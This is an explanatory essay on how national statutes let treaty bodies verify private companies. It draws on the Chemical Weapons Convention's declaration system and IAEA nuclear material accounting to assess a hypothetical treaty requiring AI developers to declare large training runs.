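# How National Laws Carry Treaty Verification to Private AI Developers

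## Why a treaty needs national law to reach a company

Treaty verification means checking whether the states that joined a treaty comply with it. Under some treaties the member states do this themselves, with satellites and their own inspectors, while under others an international organisation, called the treaty body, does it. Governments once held most of what was checked, such as missiles and test sites, but newer treaties also cover things held by private companies. Companies make the world's industrial chemicals, run many of its nuclear reactors and train nearly all of the largest AI models. A treaty body depends on each member state's national laws to learn what happens inside these companies.

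A treaty is a contract between states. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules, a treaty binds its parties, and a company cannot become one. A firm that hides a production line from inspectors has therefore usually not broken a treaty, though its government may have if it promised the other parties that such lines would be disclosed. Those parties can demand an explanation from the government, suspend its rights under the treaty or, in grave cases, go to the UN Security Council. Any pressure on the firm then comes from its own country's officials and courts.

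States have deliberately kept treaties dependent on national law to reach companies. Forcing a company to disclose information takes powers that governments rarely delegate: to demand documents, search premises, fine and imprison. A treaty body has no police or criminal courts. Europe is the main exception. The members of the European Union gave common institutions the power to make rules that bind companies directly, and Euratom, the nuclear community to which the same states belong, inspects privately owned plants on that basis. No worldwide body has comparable powers.

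Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), despite its 193 member states and deep knowledge of chemical weapons, cannot compel a company in San Francisco to hand over its tests of what an AI model knows about nerve agents. The OPCW's treaty covers chemicals, not AI models, so the organisation could not demand those tests even from the American government. Even where the treaty does apply, such as to a chemical plant in Texas, the OPCW has to go through the American government. A new treaty could cover AI models, but only national statutes can provide the authority to compel a company to comply.

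Two verification systems have worked through national law for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons outright. Many of the ingredients, though, have honest uses: thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, is one chemical step from mustard gas. The convention therefore reaches into ordinary industry. Each state party must forbid people and companies under its jurisdiction to do what the treaty forbids to states, and must set up a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. Companies report to their government, the government reports to the OPCW, and the OPCW sends inspectors, of whom there are about a hundred according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

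The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, verifies that nuclear material is not used in weapons through a system of accounts, measurements and inspections called safeguards. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities. Here too, the state first compiles national accounts of nuclear material from data supplied by plant operators, and the IAEA then checks those accounts against its own findings. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. This limits safeguards as a precedent for AI, because the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, are among the five states exempt from that requirement.

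### When a treaty becomes law at home

Countries differ on whether a treaty becomes domestic law when the government joins it. In Britain it does not, because ministers make treaties and could otherwise change the law without Parliament. A British court therefore cannot enforce a treaty against a company until Parliament passes a statute. Lawyers call this system dualist, and they call the statute implementing legislation. For example, Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, and the government ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention a month later.

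The Netherlands takes the opposite, monist, view. Under its constitution, a treaty provision that can bind everyone does so once the government publishes it, and Dutch courts must set aside a Dutch statute that conflicts with it. The United States lies between the two. Its constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that some treaty duties have no force in American courts until Congress legislates. The case concerned a judgment of the International Court of Justice on Mexican nationals whom American states had sentenced to death. The Supreme Court accepted that the judgment bound the United States internationally but held that Texas did not have to obey it. A country can therefore have an international duty that no one inside it is legally required to carry out. China's constitution has no general rule on the question,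 and the Chinese government issued domestic regulations for chemicals.

The difference matters less for verification than it seems. A treaty provision can have direct effect when it tells a private person exactly what to do or what they may claim. Verification provisions usually begin with "Each State Party shall", and they leave open which firm must file, with which office, by what date and on what form. A Dutch court could find no obligation on a company in such a provision. The Netherlands, too, has a statute to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention.

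Criminal penalties need a statute almost everywhere, even in monist countries. A court may punish only what the law had already made an offence, and a treaty that obliges states to prohibit something seldom defines the offence, sets the sentence or names the court. In 1925, for example, a federal court in Connecticut heard the case of the *Over the Top*, a British ship whose crew had sold liquor offshore during Prohibition, and held that a treaty with Britain could not make the sale a crime. Genocide and war crimes are the exception, since international tribunals have tried people for them directly under international law. But the International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies, and a false entry on a government form is not an offence of that kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state party to enact penal legislation.

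Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A state that joins a treaty but does not pass the laws needed to carry it out is therefore in breach, even if the delay is in its parliament, and it can stay in breach for some time. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998.

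### Where AI agreements stand in December 2026

No AI treaty with verification exists. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, discussed in dig.watch's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action*, is binding, and its parties report to one another on how they carry it out, but it created no inspectorate. Broader gatherings have produced less. At a summit in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement without binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. GDN Online reported that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, did not aim to produce a treaty.

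*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement by a group of leaders in September, urged UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. By 21 September, 20 countries and the European Commission had signed. A day later, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The leaders also called on companies to adopt "mandatory" testing before they release a model, but a joint statement cannot bind a company, so legislatures would have to require the testing.

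The United States and China are also discussing AI bilaterally. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (super intelligence is Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for dealing with serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's official account spent one line on the subject, as Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed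 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These accounts include nothing about what a developer must disclose, or to whom. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with American and Chinese authors, examine how the two countries could turn goals for AI into claims that each can check, though they think practical arrangements still need research, testing and talks with officials and industry.

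Unusually, developers signed the Paris Call of 9 November alongside governments. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and build in ways to shut a model down.

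A company's own signature on a political declaration is a weak substitute for state action, because the declaration creates no duty that a treaty body could enforce. The signatories themselves relied on governments, committing to safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Such an authority can compel a developer only where a national law lets it.

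The most recent push came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who urged member states at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies that build these systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). National law has to supply the means of holding those companies accountable. In September, by contrast, US President Trump brought together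 executives who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation.

### An imagined treaty and its five links

There is no real treaty to examine, so this section uses a hypothetical one. It requires each state party to declare every training run above 10^26 operations and to give the run's dates, computing power and sources of training data. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model, and an operation is a single step of arithmetic. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 100,000 such chips would cross the threshold in about a month. Few companies could attempt a project that large.

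Developer A is one of those that can. It has finished a run it would rather not declare, because competitors could work out from the date and size how far ahead it is. Or it does not mind declaring the run but does not want to disclose a dataset, such as several million books it copied without permission.

Between the treaty and the truth about Developer A lie five links:

1. The treaty puts a duty on the state, which promises the other parties a complete declaration.
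2. Implementing legislation puts a duty on the company. It orders developers to report their runs, and names the office, the deadline and the penalty.
3. The company makes its declaration. Developer A files the dates, the computing power and the data sources with the national authority.
4. The government makes its declaration. The national authority examines what developers have filed, asks questions where something looks wrong, and reports to the treaty body.
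5. Outsiders check the government's declaration against something that the government did not write, such as a measurement, a site visit or another state's records.

This chain carries duties down to the company and information back up. The outside inspectors at the end of it need not work for an international organisation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, and found that in bilateral treaties the parties used their own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. A pact between Washington and Beijing alone might therefore station Chinese officials at an American data centre. A partial precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah owned by Hercules,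 a private company.

Careless drafting can break the link between treaty and company even when everyone acts in good faith. If Developer A has its headquarters in one country and rents its chips in another, each government may assume that the other will declare the run, unless the treaty specifies which one must and both statutes follow it. The threshold will also become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely hold. A legislature that writes 10^26 into a statute without letting the national authority revise the figure may have to amend the law every other year.

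Dishonesty is harder to draft against, and it can enter in three ways. First, the company may deceive its government. Developer A leaves the run out of its filing, or reports it as two smaller ones, and the national authority passes the falsehood on in good faith. The failure is in the third link, and the error carries through to the fourth. But the government still wants the treaty to work. If it grows suspicious, it can use whatever powers its statute provides to demand electricity bills, question engineers or prosecute. All of these reach further into a company than a foreign inspector is likely to get.

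Or the government may avoid scrutinizing a company whose success it values. It may pass a weak statute, or a good one that it never enforces, and ask the company no awkward questions. Developer A then hardly needs to lie, because a vague filing is enough. The declaration to the treaty body can be false without any official knowing it, so the failure is hard to prove and the government can easily deny it. An outsider might still notice it in the enforcement record, for example if the national authority has received reports for years and never sent one back.

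The last possibility is that the government and Developer A collude. The government knows about the run, perhaps because its own military wants the model, and agrees with the company on what each of them will declare. Their declarations then match, but the match is worthless as evidence. The officials who could have exposed the company by searching its offices now keep its secret, and an engineer who talks to the treaty body may face prosecution at home. Of the five links, only the outside check is still useful to the other parties.

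## How the Chemical Weapons Convention makes companies declare

Two articles of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* create a yearly chain of declarations from companies to their governments and from governments to the OPCW. Article VI lets states make, use and trade toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, provided that they open the activity to checks. A state party must send the OPCW an initial declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, then further declarations every year, and it must admit inspectors to the plants concerned. The OPCW must avoid undue intrusion into legitimate business and protect confidential information.

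Besides the domestic ban, criminal penalties and national authority described earlier, Article VII requires each state party to apply the penalties to its own nationals abroad and to inform the OPCW of the laws it has passed. Each state chooses how to do this "in accordance with its constitutional processes", so neither article sets a filing date for companies or a sentence for lying. *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sims, 2003) puts the power to collect information first among the purposes of these laws, ahead of punishing offenders. Without that power, a state would have little to declare about private industry, even if its ban on chemical weapons were perfect.

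### The schedules and their thresholds

The convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the convention's three lists, called schedules. The schedules determine which chemicals states must report and how closely the OPCW monitors them. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, blister agents such as mustard gas, and a few of their ingredients, all of which have very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 contains industrial chemicals that are riskier than those in Schedule 3, including the ink solvent thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry often makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

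A further category of declarations does not depend on a list of chemicals. Many plants that make ordinary carbon-based chemicals, known as discrete organic chemicals, could switch to making weapons ingredients, so states must declare the larger plants as "other chemical production facilities". The threshold is lower for compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas.

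Britain wrote most of these thresholds into *The Chemical Weapons (Notification) Regulations 1996*. The Schedule 1 figure below comes from the Bureau of Export Administration's draft American rules, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). The last column shows how many British organisations filed for each category in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

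| Category | Examples | Yearly quantity above which a site is declarable | British filers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 grams in total | 1 |
| Schedule 2 | BZ (an incapacitating agent), amiton, thiodiglycol | 1 kg of BZ; 100 kg of the other toxic chemicals; 1 tonne of a precursor | 9 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, triethanolamine | 30 tonnes | 0 |
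| Other production facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 66 |

The activities that trigger a declaration also vary by schedule. A factory that only consumes thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, must declare it, while one that only consumes phosgene need not, because only production makes a site declarable under Schedule 3. The Schedule 2 test covers the previous three years, so a plant cannot avoid declaring by pausing for one. The British regulations exempted mixtures with 10 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, and plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. Without the hydrocarbon exemption, oil refineries would have had to file.

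### From a British factory to The Hague

A hypothetical plant on Teesside made 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2024 and exported 15 tonnes of it to an ink maker in Italy. At first, the government may not know that the plant handles the chemical. Section 23 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* deals with this by letting the minister order everyone who fits a certain description to come forward. The 1996 regulations in effect described everyone covered by the table above, plus importers and exporters, and set a date of 15 January each year. In this first notice, the operator gave only a name, an address and the location of each site.

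The minister then knows whom to ask and, under section 22, may serve a notice on "any person" demanding whatever information the minister reasonably believes the convention requires, in a set form and by a set date. The minister does not need to suspect wrongdoing, since section 21 provides a separate power for suspects. A second kind of notice can order a company to keep records so that the figures are available when the government wants them. Ignoring a notice is an offence, and a knowingly false answer can bring a prison sentence.

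The regulations, not section 22, set the thresholds that determine which companies must provide information without being asked, but the minister can also question companies below those thresholds. Sims recounts how campaigners, encouraged by Australian and Canadian precedents, won a clause that also applies the Act to people in the service of the Crown, including defence scientists.

Britain's national authority, an office in the energy department, collects the answers through a secure online database. It deals with about 350 organisations a year, including universities. It sent the country's declaration for 2024 to the OPCW on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the deadline, which falls 90 days after the end of the year.

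The Teesside plant appears in that declaration twice. Its own set of forms identifies the site and gives its production capacity and the quantities it handled. *Declaration Forms and Activity Codes*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, lists the whole set, with separate sheets for the site, the plants on it and each chemical above the threshold. The 40 tonnes also go into a national total. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) has a one-page form for the national total of each Schedule 3 chemical, with boxes for the amounts produced, imported and exported. Another form breaks down the trade by country, so the OPCW can compare the exports to Italy that Britain reported with the imports from Britain that Italy reported.

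Suppose a wholesaler in Leeds imported 300 kilograms of thiodiglycol to sell to laboratories. That is less than one tonne, so the wholesaler reports it to the national authority, which adds the amount to the national total and does not pass on the wholesaler's name. Britain sets no minimum for these smaller returns. As a result, 253 organisations contributed to the totals in 2025, while nine filed for Schedule 2 sites. Under the American draft rules, the national authority would likewise not forward the details of firms that only imported or exported. The national authority therefore always knows more than the OPCW, which must trust it to add the figures correctly.

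Companies also report their plans. Under the 1996 regulations, the Teesside operator had to notify the government by 30 June if it expected to exceed the threshold the following year, or 45 days before starting if it made the plan later. The state sends plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins, and plans for Schedule 1 chemicals at least 90 days before. Inspectors can then visit during production instead of studying records afterwards. They made five visits to Britain in 2025, three to producers of discrete organic chemicals and two to the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down.

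The number of British organisations filing returns for Schedule 3 sites fell from 14 in 1998 to none in 2025, and the number filing for discrete organic chemicals fell from 153 to 66. Closures in the chemical industry are the likely reason, but a foreign government with only these counts could not rule out that some companies had stopped filing when they were still required to.

Britain is also more punctual than many. For 2023, 88 states declared some relevant activity and 77 per cent of them did so on time, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). The number of late states peaked at 48 for the 2003 declarations and fell to eight for the 2018 declarations, but has since been between 15 and 28. For 2025, 66 states with something to declare filed by the deadline of 31 March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual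 Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Kuwait filed its declaration for 2024 on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. The OPCW's staff respond to lateness with reminders, training and advice. When eight states that had declared activity for 2022 sent nothing for 2023, the staff wrote to ask whether they still had anything to declare.

### How many states have the laws

By 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 states parties had reported some implementing legislation, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The legislation in 130 of these states covered all the measures the OPCW calls initial: definitions, controls on listed chemicals and reporting of trade in them, prohibitions, penalties, application to nationals abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a national authority. The other 36 had covered some of these measures. The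 remaining 27 states parties had either passed no implementing legislation or not reported any. Only Somalia had no national authority.

This is a large improvement on 2003, when Sims counted 42 states, 28 per cent of members, whose laws covered all the key areas. Progress has since slowed. Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the number of states with a full set of initial measures had risen by only two in a year.

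The figure of 130 is also weak evidence that states can obtain production data from factories, since the initial measures are the minimum for a country with no declarable industry. Countries with declarable plants need further powers, and the counts for those are lower. The OPCW recorded 118 states with full rules for reporting the production of Schedule 2 chemicals. It also recorded 118 with full powers to give inspectors access, and 12 more with partial ones. Many of the other states may have no plants to declare, since only 90 declared any activity for 2024. But the OPCW notes that some states with declarable plants have yet to report any of these further measures.

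All of these figures are based on governments' own reports. In 2025, 136 states answered the OPCW's request for an update, and for the rest its staff generally kept the previous entry. Only nine of the 27 states with no recorded law replied. Some governments reported less legislation than the year before, and a number of national authorities admitted that they had no full overview of their own country's laws, partly because other ministries do not keep them informed. The number of states recorded as having rules for initial industrial declarations fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025, probably because the records improved rather than because many states repealed their rules. The OPCW holds the text of at least some of the laws for 159 states, so its lawyers can check much of what governments report, but the texts do not show whether the laws are enforced.

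### The American gap, 1997 to 2000

The United States joined the treaty without such a law. The Senate approved ratification on 24 April 1997, the United States ratified the next day, and the convention took effect on 29 April. The country then had 30 days to submit its initial declaration, including the part on private industry.

The government could open its own sites without waiting for Congress. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Smithson, 1998) reported that by the winter, OPCW inspectors were continuously monitoring the destruction of American weapons at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and at Tooele in Utah, and had visited former weapons plants and defence research sites. Chemical companies had supported ratification and accepted the burden of reporting, but without a statute they had no instructions on what to report. Both houses of Congress had passed an implementing bill in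 1997, but the House attached an unrelated provision (a "rider") just before the recess, the Senate did not vote on it, and the bill died. Some members had also tried to use the bill to narrow the treaty's inspection rules.

Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act on 21 October 1998, 18 months after ratification. The Act empowered the government to demand declarations from companies and protected the business secrets in them, but companies still had no form to fill in. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration published draft regulations in July 1999 and the final version at the end of December, 14 months after the Act. The draft had given companies 90 days from the final version to file, so the first industry declarations were due to the government at about the end of March 2000. They were to include Schedule 2 activity as far back as 1994. The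 United States could submit its declaration to the OPCW only after receiving them, nearly three years late.

Other parties had acted earlier. Australia passed its law in 1994 and Canada in 1995, well before the convention took effect, and Britain's notification regulations came into force in November 1996. In 1997, 132 British organisations reported on discrete organic chemicals, nine on Schedule 2 chemicals and 11 on Schedule 3 chemicals. OPCW inspectors made nine visits to British Schedule 2 and 3 sites in 1998 and 1999, when they had no declared American plants in those categories to visit. But Smithson found that roughly 30 of more than 100 member states had not met the initial paperwork requirements, and that some of the declarations the OPCW received were incomplete.

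The United States admitted inspectors to its own weapons sites but, in the same months and under the same treaty, declared nothing for its chemical industry, which was willing to cooperate. The difference was that officials controlled the weapons sites but needed a statute to direct the companies. This contrast largely answers the objection that the American case proves little because a Congress reluctant to pass the law might have obstructed declarations in some other way.

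Almost half of the delay came after Congress had passed the statute, while officials drafted rules and forms. A government that wanted its AI developers to declare from the first day would have to finish both the statute and the regulations before the treaty took effect, as Britain did for chemicals. Otherwise developers in one country might spend years opening their records while rivals in another filed nothing, and the first country would have good reason to stop requiring declarations.

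### When the list changes

A working national law can also fall behind the treaty. In November 2019 the convention's member states agreed to add three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The additions included Novichok nerve agents, one of which attackers had used in the English city of Salisbury the year before. The convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists, so the additions took effect quickly at the international level. They bound every state party from 7 June 2020, 180 days after the OPCW's Director-General notified the states of the change.

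National laws changed far more slowly. Five years later, the OPCW recorded the change as in effect in only 82 of the 193 states. Another 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. The change was in effect in 21 of the 29 countries in the Western group and 13 of the 52 in Africa.

How a country's law refers to the schedules affects what it takes to add a new chemical. The OPCW's staff found at least four methods. Some countries copy the schedules into a statute, so adding a chemical may need an act of parliament. Others attach them to regulations or include them in a national control list, and ministers can usually amend either on their own. A fourth group refers directly to the schedules in the convention. If the courts read that reference to mean the current list, the law changes whenever the schedules do. The OPCW's figure of 82 includes states where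 the change took effect automatically.

The lag does less harm with chemicals than it might seem to. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already a breach of the treaty, because the ban also covers toxic chemicals that are not on any list. Countries that lag behind lack only the duty to license and report the new substances. Many of the 99 countries also have little chemical industry.

A compute threshold would have no such ban behind it. In the imagined AI treaty, a training run is lawful, and whether Developer A must report it depends only on the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the treaty's members lowered the threshold to 10^25 but a country kept the old figure in its statute, a company there could legally leave a run between the two undeclared.

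A threshold for computing power would also need to change more often. Britain's threshold of 200 tonnes for discrete organic chemicals is the same today as in 1996, because the amount of nerve agent that kills a person has not changed. Better training methods let AI developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and cheaper chips let more developers exceed a fixed threshold. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. At that rate, the five years in which 82 states adopted the Schedule 1 change would span between two and ten cycles, and even the treaty's own 180 days would last as long as the shortest cycle.

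The implementing legislation for an AI treaty should therefore leave the number out. It could refer to the threshold in the treaty "as amended from time to time", which is the fastest method but gives a foreign majority a say in what counts as an offence at home. Some constitutions would not allow that, and some parliaments would refuse even where it is allowed. A reasonable second best is the British approach, in which ministers set the descriptions in regulations that either House of Parliament can annul. A revision then takes weeks of drafting but no new act. A statute could add a deadline, such as requiring the minister to act within 60 days of a change to the treaty.

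Two other features of the British system would help until the rules are updated. A power like section 22, which has no threshold, would let the national authority question a developer whose run fell just below the reporting threshold. Developers could also be required to report smaller runs to the national authority, which would send only a total abroad. Its officials could then notice if two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations had produced a single model. The OPCW's equivalent could not detect this from the total, so it would still depend on those officials to check.

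Only some countries would have to update their rules quickly. Few companies can attempt a run of 10^26 operations, and a handful of governments have authority over them and over the largest data centres. If those governments updated their rules within weeks, the treaty could work for a while even if 99 others were slow, at least until a developer rented enough chips in one of the slower countries.

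## How nuclear safeguards use national accounts

Chemical companies report once a year, and the OPCW inspects some of the sites they report. Companies that handle uranium or plutonium must keep running accounts of the material, and the IAEA audits the national system that combines those accounts. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153, sets out these rules. It is the model for the IAEA's agreements with states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

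Under INFCIRC/153, each state must run a state system of accounting and control, which records the nuclear material in the country and who holds it. The IAEA must make full use of this system and avoid repeating its work. But it must also take its own measurements, because it is checking the same government that keeps the accounts, and a government planning to build a bomb would make sure its accounts added up.

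The objective of safeguards is to detect in good time any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The IAEA therefore does not have to prove that missing plutonium went into a bomb. If it cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, its Board of Governors may take the matter to the UN Security Council. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA (2025).

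### From the plant's books to the IAEA's findings

Before any uranium arrives at a private company's factory in Japan that turns uranium powder into reactor fuel, the government sends the IAEA the factory's design. The two sides also divide the factory into material balance areas, which are zones small enough that staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. If one step of the process is a trade secret, the government can ask for a separate zone around it, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without studying the machinery.

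Accounting starts with the operator, whose staff weigh each batch, note its composition and log every movement. The operator must keep these records for at least five years. Usually once a year, it also takes a physical inventory, stopping to measure all the uranium present.

The company's figures then go to the government. In Japan, the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) has processed operators' reports and analysed discrepancies in them on the government's behalf. The government reports each month's changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month, and the full balance within 30 days of a physical inventory. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the national authority's tasks also include checking how well operators keep their accounts and testing whether measurement error can explain any shortfall. The IAEA later runs the same test and assesses how effective the national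 system is.

Next, the IAEA compares the government's reports with the factory's records, and what one site reports shipping with what another reports receiving. If the supplier recorded 100 kilograms in a drum and the factory measured 95, someone has to explain the 5-kilogram difference.

Inspectors also visit the factory to measure the material. They count drums, weigh a random selection, take radiation readings and send duplicate samples to the IAEA's laboratories. They check the company's scales too, since a badly calibrated scale could make a false account look consistent. The glossary lists tricks these checks have to detect, such as replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing uranium from another plant for an inspection.

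Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since inspectors last measured its contents, and a camera records movements in a storage hall. INFCIRC/153 calls these measures "complementary" to accounting. Inspectors do not have to measure everything again as long as the seal and camera records are unbroken. Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent in June 2025. That figure is still in the accounts, but nobody outside Iran can confirm where the uranium is, and a European Union statement to the IAEA's board said the agency had been unable to verify it since then.

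The IAEA gives the government separate statements on the results of inspections and on its conclusions for each material balance area. The statements of conclusions include how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. The IAEA also publishes yearly findings on whole countries. It reported reaching a conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024. It drew none for the other 15, which had little or no nuclear material and still used an outdated agreement that limits IAEA checks.

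### How measurement error can hide a bomb

Material unaccounted for is the difference between what the books show and what a physical inventory finds:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 7,500, ships 7,450 and measures 242 at the end. It should have 250, so 8 kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a significant quantity, because it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive with that amount.

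At a power station, the recorded amount of nuclear material minus the amount found should be zero. The fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count, so a missing one means a mistake or a theft. A plant that handles powders and liquids almost never gets zero, because some plutonium sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, and every instrument has some error. The result can even be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

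The same percentage error in measurement can hide more missing material at a larger plant. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisited a calculation by Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan. The plant was designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and Miller's figures imply about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium annually. With a measurement error of 1 per cent, the typical uncertainty in the yearly balance is 75 kilograms, or about nine significant quantities.

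Inspectors must choose how large a shortfall should raise the alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, the threshold is 1.645 times the uncertainty, or about 123 kilograms. To catch a thief 95 per cent of the time, the theft must exceed that threshold by the same margin again. Miller's answer was therefore 246 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs. Smaller thefts would usually go unnoticed if the yearly balance were the only check, as the same assumptions show:

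| Plutonium taken over a year | Chance that the balance raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 96 kg (8 kg a month) | 36% |
| 246 kg | 95% |

A government that took one bomb's worth would therefore be hardly more likely to set off the alarm than one that took nothing. Miller did this work in 1990, but the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary still lists the expected error for plutonium at such plants as 1 per cent.

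More frequent balances would help, since less plutonium passes through a plant in a week than in a year. Miller found that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kilograms, but Lyman points out that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Operators can instead estimate what is inside the equipment while it runs, a method called near-real-time accounting. The British reprocessing plant Thorp was supposed to be using this method when a pipe broke and liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium leaked inside the plant. The accounting staff noticed the problem before the safety systems did, but only after eight months.

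Resolving a discrepancy can also take years. By 1994, a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan had 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. Most of it was probably stuck in the equipment, but measurements of it there had an error of about 15 per cent, so the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kilograms had left the factory. It asked the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. The clean-up cost $100 million and had reduced the unaccounted-for plutonium to less than 10 kilograms by November 1996.

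Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticised plutonium reprocessing, and these cases are all failures of the system. They also concern only accounting. A thief at Rokkasho would have to keep the yearly balance plausible and also get the plutonium past cameras and radiation detectors. Still, the world's best-developed system of national accounts cannot detect the loss of one bomb's worth of material at its largest plants through accounting alone.

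### What the Additional Protocol adds

Even perfect accounts miss material that never enters them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme despite its safeguards agreement. The IAEA concluded that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities, and that it needed new legal authority for some of the measures involved. States grant that authority by accepting an Additional Protocol, which widens what they declare to the IAEA and where inspectors may go. The IAEA's board approved a model text in 1997 (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

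A state with a protocol declares places that may hold no uranium, including mines, every building on a nuclear site, and factories that make specialised equipment, such as rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The state also reports each factory's scale of operations. Mayhew (2023) describes the listed activities as chokepoints on the way to material for a weapon. The first declaration is due 180 days after the protocol takes effect, and updates are due by 15 May each year.

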